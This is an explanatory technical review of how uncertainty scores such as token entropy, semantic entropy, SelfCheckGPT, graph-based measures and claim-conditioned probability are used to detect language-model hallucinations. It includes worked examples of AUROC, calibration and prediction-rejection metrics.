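# Using model uncertainty to detect and reduce hallucinations and to guide chain-of-thought reasoning

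## Hallucination, uncertainty and how a score is judged

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It sometimes writes false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These usually read as fluently as true statements, so researchers have looked for a warning sign in the process that produces the text. They use an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the model is less sure. A developer can use the score to flag a statement for checking, withhold an answer or steer the model's step-by-step reasoning. How well these uses work depends on how closely the score matches whether the model's statements are true.

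### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that lacks support in the evidence the model should have used. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, classifies hallucinations by that evidence. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text supplied with the question. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model receives a news article where the company TechCorp misses analysts' revenue forecasts, and writes a summary where TechCorp exceeds them. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with what the model should have learned in training. In an example from *HalluLens*, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and the model praises its unusual collection of novels.

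The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted. In older work on summarisation, as Liu and colleagues recount, "extrinsic" described anything in a summary that a reader could not verify from the source document, even if it was true. Under the newer definition, such a statement counts as intrinsic because the document does not support it. Rates of extrinsic hallucination reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

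Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. That is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. Most experiments do not make this distinction. They mark each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, so much of what the literature reports as hallucination detection is strictly error detection. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, object that most evaluations test uncertainty against broad notions such as correctness, and few against an explicit criterion for hallucination.

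### Token probabilities and entropy

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is why the same question can get different answers on different occasions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

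$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the answer. Long answers get small products just because they are long, so many methods take the $T$-th root. For three tokens with probability 0.9 each, the product is about 0.73 and its cube root is 0.9.

Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at a single step:

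$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to about 0.11. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero.

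Token entropy measures uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. For example, a model may be certain that the answer is Paris but still have high entropy at the first token, because it could begin with either "Paris" or "The capital is Paris". Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing the meanings of several sampled answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources for an uncertainty score: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal states, and the model's stated confidence.

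### Missing knowledge and several valid answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is called epistemic, and more or better training data could reduce it.

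*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. Repeated answers will vary here too, and all of them can be right. Uncertainty that comes from the question or the data, regardless of what the model has learned, is called aleatoric. Many researchers also use the term for uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026).

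A score based on probabilities can be the same whether a question has many correct answers or the model doesn't know the answer. If the model divides its probability evenly among $N$ answers, each gets $1/N$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\log N$. This is 2.3 nats both for a model choosing among ten valid desert animals and for one guessing blindly among ten possible birthdays. But any of the animals is correct, while nearly every date is false, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, as Kalai and colleagues point out. That is why only epistemic uncertainty suggests a hallucination. Their theory quantifies the link between hallucination and missing knowledge. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, before any further training, should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

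In theory the two parts come apart neatly. Imagine many models with different internal weights $w$, all plausible given the training data $D$, and average their predictions. Kang and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part. The last term measures how much the models' predictions differ, which is the epistemic part. If two models both give heads and tails 50% each for a fair coin, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives 100% probability to 3 July and the other gives 100% to 15 June, the total is also 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic.

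Training a large language model many times is too expensive to do routinely, so most methods measure the spread of one model's output, which mixes the two parts of the uncertainty. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by testing only on questions with clear-cut answers and treating any remaining ambiguity as negligible. That is reasonable for an experiment, but chatbot users also ask ambiguous questions.

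### Thresholds and AUROC

An uncertainty score can detect hallucinations if we flag every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the wrong answers with no false alarms. It misses the one at 0.2, which is a confident hallucination, a wrong answer to which the model gives low uncertainty. Any threshold low enough to catch it also flags at least two of the three right answers.

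Choosing a threshold requires answers already marked right or wrong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether a threshold still works on new questions. They chose thresholds on 500 answers to catch a given share of the errors, applied them to 1,000 others, and averaged the gap between the intended and actual share over all targets from 0 to 100%. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, semantic entropy missed its target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds were chosen on other trivia questions, and by 7.3 points when they were chosen on school mathematics problems. The probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct missed by 3.5 points with the trivia thresholds and 25.5 points with the mathematics thresholds. A detector whose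 threshold was set on one kind of question may therefore catch a very different share of errors on another.

Because thresholds are so local, researchers usually compare scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The six answers form nine pairs of one wrong and one right. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than only the right answer at 0.1. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the same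 7/9. Kang and colleagues ran sixteen detection methods on 1,000 trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B and got AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.86.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers, and 50 of the model's 1,000 answers are wrong. The detector flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about five in six flags are false alarms. For this reason, Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

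### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. The number itself matters when, for instance, a user reads "80% sure" and has to decide whether to act on it. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and doesn't show whether any single answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers.

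Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

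$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Each of the six uncertainty scores is subtracted from 1 to give a confidence, and the table compares these confidences with two altered versions of them. The ECE column uses two bins, one for confidences below 0.5 and one for the rest.

| Confidences | Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
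| Original | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Squeezed above 0.9 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All equal | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Compressing the confidences into the range above 0.9 keeps their order, so the score ranks answers as well as before and the AUROC is unchanged. But the score is now badly calibrated, because the average confidence is 96% and only half the answers are right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 instead makes the ECE zero, because half the answers are right, but the score can no longer rank them.

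ECE also depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of two, each of the original confidences falls in its own bin and the ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.37. The effect is extreme here because there are only six answers, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to binning among ECE's general weaknesses. The Brier score is harder to game, since its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. However, *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it combines calibration, how well the confidences separate easy cases from hard ones, and the difficulty of the data, so a better Brier score alone does not show which of these improved.

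Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems right when people read the confidence scores themselves, but too strong for flagging hallucinations with a threshold, which only requires scores that rank answers well. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because developers can use labelled data to rescale the confidences afterwards. Rescaling that preserves the order does not change AUROC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, so it cannot fix a score that ranks badly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's complaint that developers don't report calibration is harder to dispute. They checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

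### Accuracy against coverage

Uncertainty scores are often used to let a model decline some questions, which is called abstention. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. If the model answers all six questions above, its accuracy is 50%. Withholding the two most uncertain answers cuts coverage to four in six and raises accuracy to 75%. Withholding more lowers accuracy again, to 67% with three answers left and 50% with two, because the right answers at 0.5 and 0.3 are withheld before the wrong answer at 0.2.

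The prediction–rejection ratio, or PRR, condenses this curve into one number by comparing the score with random withholding and with an oracle that always withholds the wrong answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. For the six answers, we can approximate this area by averaging accuracy over the six coverage levels. The average is 0.67 for the score, 0.81 for the oracle and 0.50 for random withholding, which gives a PRR of about 0.55. A PRR of zero means the score does no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it does worse. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve, while Goloburda and colleagues stop once 75% of the answers are withheld, arguing that no real system would refuse everything, so their figures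 are not directly comparable.

Goloburda and colleagues used PRR to test uncertainty methods when missing knowledge is not the only source of uncertainty. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each, one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models. On the single-answer questions, semantic entropy reached an average PRR of 0.59, and the confidence the models stated in words reached 0.61. With several acceptable answers, these fell to 0.43 and 0.26, and every other method fell too, because the methods counted variation among correct answers as uncertainty. Mixing the vague questions in with the single-answer ones also hurt every method, because the models mostly settled on one reading of a vague question and answered it consistently, which made their uncertainty scores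 too low. Results from trivia questions with one clear answer therefore probably overstate somewhat how well these methods work.

### Chain of thought

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One complete sampled chain is a trace. Researchers can score the uncertainty of a token, a reasoning step, the whole trace or the final answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that an overconfident mistake early in a trace often leads to a wrong final answer. Checking only the final answer does not show where the reasoning went wrong. Goloburda and colleagues left reasoning models out of their experiment because separate traces can take different paths to an answer and errors spread from one step to the next.

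## Detecting hallucinations by comparing several answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each looked plausible on its own, but at most one could be right. Repeating a question often exposes invented details in this way, because a model tends to give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact. Otherwise, it spreads its probability over many candidates, so the detail changes from one answer to the next. Several detection methods therefore sample multiple answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree in meaning.

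### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the meanings of the sampled answers. The number of samples is typically five or ten, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026).

The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At zero, the model always writes its most probable token, so every answer is identical. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because lower temperatures made the answers too similar and higher ones made them less accurate.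 *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was a larger study that used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

The next step is to identify which answers mean the same thing. Two answers are equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. "He was born on 15 June" entails "He was born in June", but not the reverse, so these two fail. Kuhn and colleagues ran the test with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question before each answer because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own.

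The software then groups the answers. It takes them one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. With $M$ answers, of which $n_c$ fall into group $c$, the count-based version of semantic entropy is:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M} \log \frac{n_c}{M}$$

Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July six times, 15 June three times and 1 January once. These three dates contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which is about 0.90 nats. If no two of the ten answers agreed, the entropy would reach its maximum of $\log 10$, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39.

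Finally, the detector flags the answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag this one. But if all ten answers were 3 July, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would not flag the answer, even though Kalai was born in autumn.

Entropy over wordings would be misleading. Ten correct answers that all use different words have an entropy of 2.30 nats as strings, the same as ten answers that contradict one another. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the wordings but only 0.33 over the meanings. If the second answer were "Rome", both entropies would be 0.94 nats.

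When the model's token probabilities are available, a likelihood-weighted version can use them instead of counts. It adds up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group $C_i$ and divides by the total for all groups:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j} \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues correct each answer's probability for length by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ here is the number of tokens. The corrected probabilities can add up to more than 1, so they divide each group's sum by the total. Suppose one group has two answers with corrected probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and another has one answer with 0.3. The total is 1.2, so the groups get 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The count-based version gives the groups two thirds and one third, and the entropy is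 0.64 nats. They found that the two versions detected errors about equally well, so the count-based version can be used with little loss of accuracy when a company's service returns only text.

### Results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four versions of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the model answered from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than entropy over wordings. On TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so on trivia most of the method's ability to detect wrong answers comes from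 how many different answers the model gives.

Farquhar and colleagues used newer models and a wider range of questions. They tested six open chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. They removed any supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. GPT-4 marked the answers against references. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, reached 0.687. The probe did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets, a problem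 semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and at other times KRAS G12D. Their claim excludes errors that a model has learned consistently from its training data (such as common misconceptions), systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward.

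They nevertheless counted every wrong answer in their experiments, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle catch the other kinds too. That argument is weak, since the probe was trained on only 400 questions per set and may have done worse because it was a poor detector.

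Tests on consistent errors show the limit more directly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The experiment used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, and more varied sampling might have improved the result somewhat. But *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 0.95, using agreement between samples to tell right from wrong was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

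Taking more samples or sampling more randomly would make identical answers less common, but *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that both add computation and instability. It proposes training the model to give more varied answers instead. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) takes candidate answers from a set of predictors and compares the probabilities each predictor gives them. This could expose an error that only some of the predictors make, but not a misconception that all of them learned.

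### Splitting long answers into claims

Two versions of a biography can agree on some facts and differ on others. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single entropy value for a whole text cannot show which claim is doubtful. Resampling each sentence does not solve this, because the original sentence may be about the person's profession and the new one about their family.

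Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model then split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. For the claim that a woman was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was she born?" GPT-4 answered each question three times without access to the claim. The researchers computed semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.

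Including the original claim raises the entropy from 0 to 0.56 if all three new answers give York, because the groups then have sizes 3 and 1. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than an adapted version of P(True), although P(True) did slightly better once at least 20% of the claims had been withheld. Most errors came from the questions, which sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a single paragraph.

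*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a procedure that takes less compute and needs no questions. It samples 25 new responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. However, a claim that all 25 responses contradict has an entropy of zero, the same as one they all support.

### SelfCheckGPT

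Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, also check long passages using only the model's text. Their method gives each sentence its own score, based on how well it agrees with other responses to the same prompt. They tried five ways to measure agreement:

- BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, compares the sentence with the most similar sentence in each sample.
- A question-answering system answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence, using first the original passage and then each sample.
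- A simple word-frequency model, built from the samples and the passage, finds the sentence's rarest word.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- A language model says whether each sample supports the sentence.

In the last variant, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and a sentence's score is the average over the samples. If six of 20 samples support a sentence and 14 do not, the sentence scores 0.7.

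Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, finding errors in 73% of them. They then drew 20 more samples of each article at a temperature of 1. Because errors were so common, even random scores had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.73 for finding false sentences. The language-model and entailment variants both reached 0.93. Scoring each sentence by the probability of its least likely token reached 0.88, which beat the other three sampling variants. So repeated sampling was clearly better than token probabilities only when a capable model compared the texts.

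In the same experiment, the correlation between the language model's scores for whole passages and the human labels rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when the model checked each sentence against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. Agreement between samples was therefore a useful but weaker substitute for a reference text.

The language-model variant needs about 160 checks per article, because it compares each of about eight sentences with each of 20 samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment variant as the practical choice because it runs on a much smaller model. They also note that a single sentence can mix true and false statements, which a sentence-level score cannot separate.

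### Partial agreement and graphs

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision about whether they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these decisions by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Some cases have no clear answer. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. All three answers agree with the reference, but Farquhar and colleagues report that the detector put the year and the full date into separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. For biographies, they used a looser test that matched two answers if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead uses a multilingual model to compare answers by the similarity of their numerical representations. This still requires a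 cut-off, which the paper sets at 0.75.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, avoid the cut-off by treating the answers as a graph. Each answer is a point, and the link between two answers has a weight $w_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, the average probability of entailment in the two directions. The simplest score uses an answer's degree $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, its total similarity to all $m$ answers, including itself:

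$$C_{\text{Deg}}(i) = \frac{d_i}{m}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

Suppose the weight between two birthday answers is 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. With groups of 6, 3 and 1, the uncertainty $U_{\text{Deg}}$ is $1 - (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54$. The confidence $C_{\text{Deg}}$ is 0.6 for 3 July, 0.3 for 15 June and 0.1 for 1 January. Semantic entropy is a single number for the whole question, 0.90, so it cannot rank the three dates.

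Another score counts meanings without forcing them into groups. Lin and colleagues compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how its points are connected:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The birthday answers score exactly 3, the number of groups. If two answers such as "Olympia" and "Greece" had a similarity of 0.5, they would score 1.33, between one meaning and two. A third score, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to place the answers in space and measures how far they lie from the centre. Kernel Language Entropy, which Agnimo and colleagues included in their comparison, computes an entropy from a similar graph, so partial agreement lowers the entropy gradually.

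When the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered TriviaQA questions, keeping only the half with the lowest $U_{\text{Deg}}$ raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Plotting accuracy against the share of questions withheld gave an area under the curve of 0.85 for $U_{\text{Deg}}$, 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.87 for a perfect ranking. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than $U_{\text{Deg}}$, at 0.94 compared with 0.93.

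The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph score. Lin and colleagues asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating and got ten mostly useless answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of the answers contradicted one another, so uncertainty was low when measured by contradiction. But they did not support one another either, so uncertainty was high when measured by entailment.

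*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines semantic entropy, Laplacian scores and kernel entropy into a single confidence score. Once its 20 samples are available, computing all of the scores takes little more computation than computing one.

### The cost of sampling

Most of the computation goes into generating the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that their entailment model could compare two answers in less time than the main model took to write one token. But drawing ten samples means generating ten extra answers to every question. Semantic entropy probes avoid this by predicting the score from the model's internal states, while other researchers have tried to estimate it well from fewer samples.

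The count-based formula underestimates entropy when there are few samples, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is only 0.35. McCabe and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those that have not yet appeared.

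*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics instead. The method starts with a prior belief about how the model's probability is divided among meanings, updates it with each sample and computes the expected entropy. If there are two possible meanings and all divisions are equally plausible at first, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46 nats, and ten give 0.25. The count-based formula gives 0 in both cases.

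The estimate also uses the fact that a meaning's probability is at least the combined probability of the distinct answers seen so far that express it. A single answer with a probability of 0.95 is therefore enough to show that the entropy is low. The method keeps sampling until the variance of its estimate is small enough, so harder questions get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues report that it matched the AUROC of earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six instead of ten. The method needs token probabilities, and it also needs 200 example questions to estimate how many meanings are likely.

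They also tested fixed numbers of samples on trivia, general knowledge, Google searches and school mathematics. The table averages the AUROCs over these four sets.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral Small (24B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based, 2 samples | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian, 2 samples | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Count-based, 5 samples | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, 5 samples | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
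| P(True) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The Bayesian estimator with two samples performed nearly as well as the count-based formula with five. When both used five samples, its advantage was only one or two points, so it helps most when very few samples are available. P(True) was worse than guessing on Llama 2 but nearly matched semantic entropy on Mistral Small, the largest and newest of the three models. Farquhar and colleagues had already found that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might become more competitive. Semantic entropy may therefore have had a large lead in the early experiments partly because those models judged their own answers badly, and the lead could be smaller on today's much larger models.

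## Detecting hallucinations from a single answer

Several methods need only one answer, so they take less compute than methods that sample repeatedly. They use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's own assessment of the answer, or the internal states that produced it. Many score the specific answer a user receives, while semantic entropy scores the question as a whole. Kang and colleagues treat these as two levels of uncertainty.

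### Sequence probability

The product of an answer's token probabilities gives a score at almost no extra cost. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, subtract the product from 1 to get the uncertainty of a claim $C$, which is a set of words within the answer:

$$U_{\text{seq}}(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

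Suppose a model writes "The magazine launched in 1962", and only the year is in doubt. For simplicity, each word is one token.

| Word | Probability | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | "Its" 0.1 |
| magazine | 0.9 | "editor" 0.1 |
| launched | 0.6 | "started" 0.2, "covers" 0.2 |
| in | 0.9 | "on" 0.1 |
| 1962 | 0.5 | "1963" 0.3, "the" 0.2 |

The product is 0.22, so the uncertainty is 0.78. Moving the 0.3 probability from "1963" to "1962" would remove the doubt about the year but lower the uncertainty only to 0.65, because the model could still have phrased the sentence differently or made another claim, such as that the magazine launched in the United States.

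Length normalisation takes the fifth root of the product, which raises the confidence in the original sentence from 0.22 to 0.74. This removes the penalty for length, but it can hide a single doubtful word. If a 20-word sentence contains one date with probability 0.5 and every other word has probability 1, the normalised confidence is 0.97. Using the probability of the least likely token instead gives 0.5, but in other sentences that token may be unlikely only because several wordings were possible.

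*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) compared these two scores on six question sets answered by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. The probability of the least likely token worked better on the four sets about facts, science and common sense, and the length-normalised probability on the two sets of school mathematics. A developer therefore has to test both scores on the kind of question the system will receive.

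### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues identify three reasons a model may divide its probability among several words. It may have several claims it could make next, several ways to phrase the same claim, or several candidate facts, such as different years. Only the last suggests a factual error, so their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), excludes the other two from its uncertainty score.

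For each word, the method takes the ten most probable candidates, including the word itself, and puts each one in the word's place. An entailment model then compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the candidate has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate gives a different answer to the same question. If it does neither, the method treats the candidate as the start of a different claim and ignores it. The score for the word is:

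$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate for word $j$. In the example, "started" means the same as "launched", and "covers" begins a different claim, so the score for "launched" is $(0.6 + 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1$. For the year, "1963" contradicts "1962" and "the" begins a different claim, so the score is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625$. "Magazine" scores 1 because "editor" begins a different claim, and the method gives function words such as "the" and "in" a score of 1. The uncertainty of the claim is 1 minus the product of the word scores, or 0.375. If the model were sure of the year, the claim's uncertainty would be 0 with this method and 0.65 with sequence probability.

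Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on claims from English biographies written by four models. They labeled the claims with FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. CCP had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for sequence probability. They also had people label 100 claims from one model. On these claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore had 0.72, but 100 claims are too few to show that CCP is better than looking facts up.

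CCP scored lower on GPT-3.5 than on any other model. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token. That probably explains little of the gap, since cutting the number from ten to five on another model lowered CCP's score by only 0.02, and every other method also did poorly on GPT-3.5.

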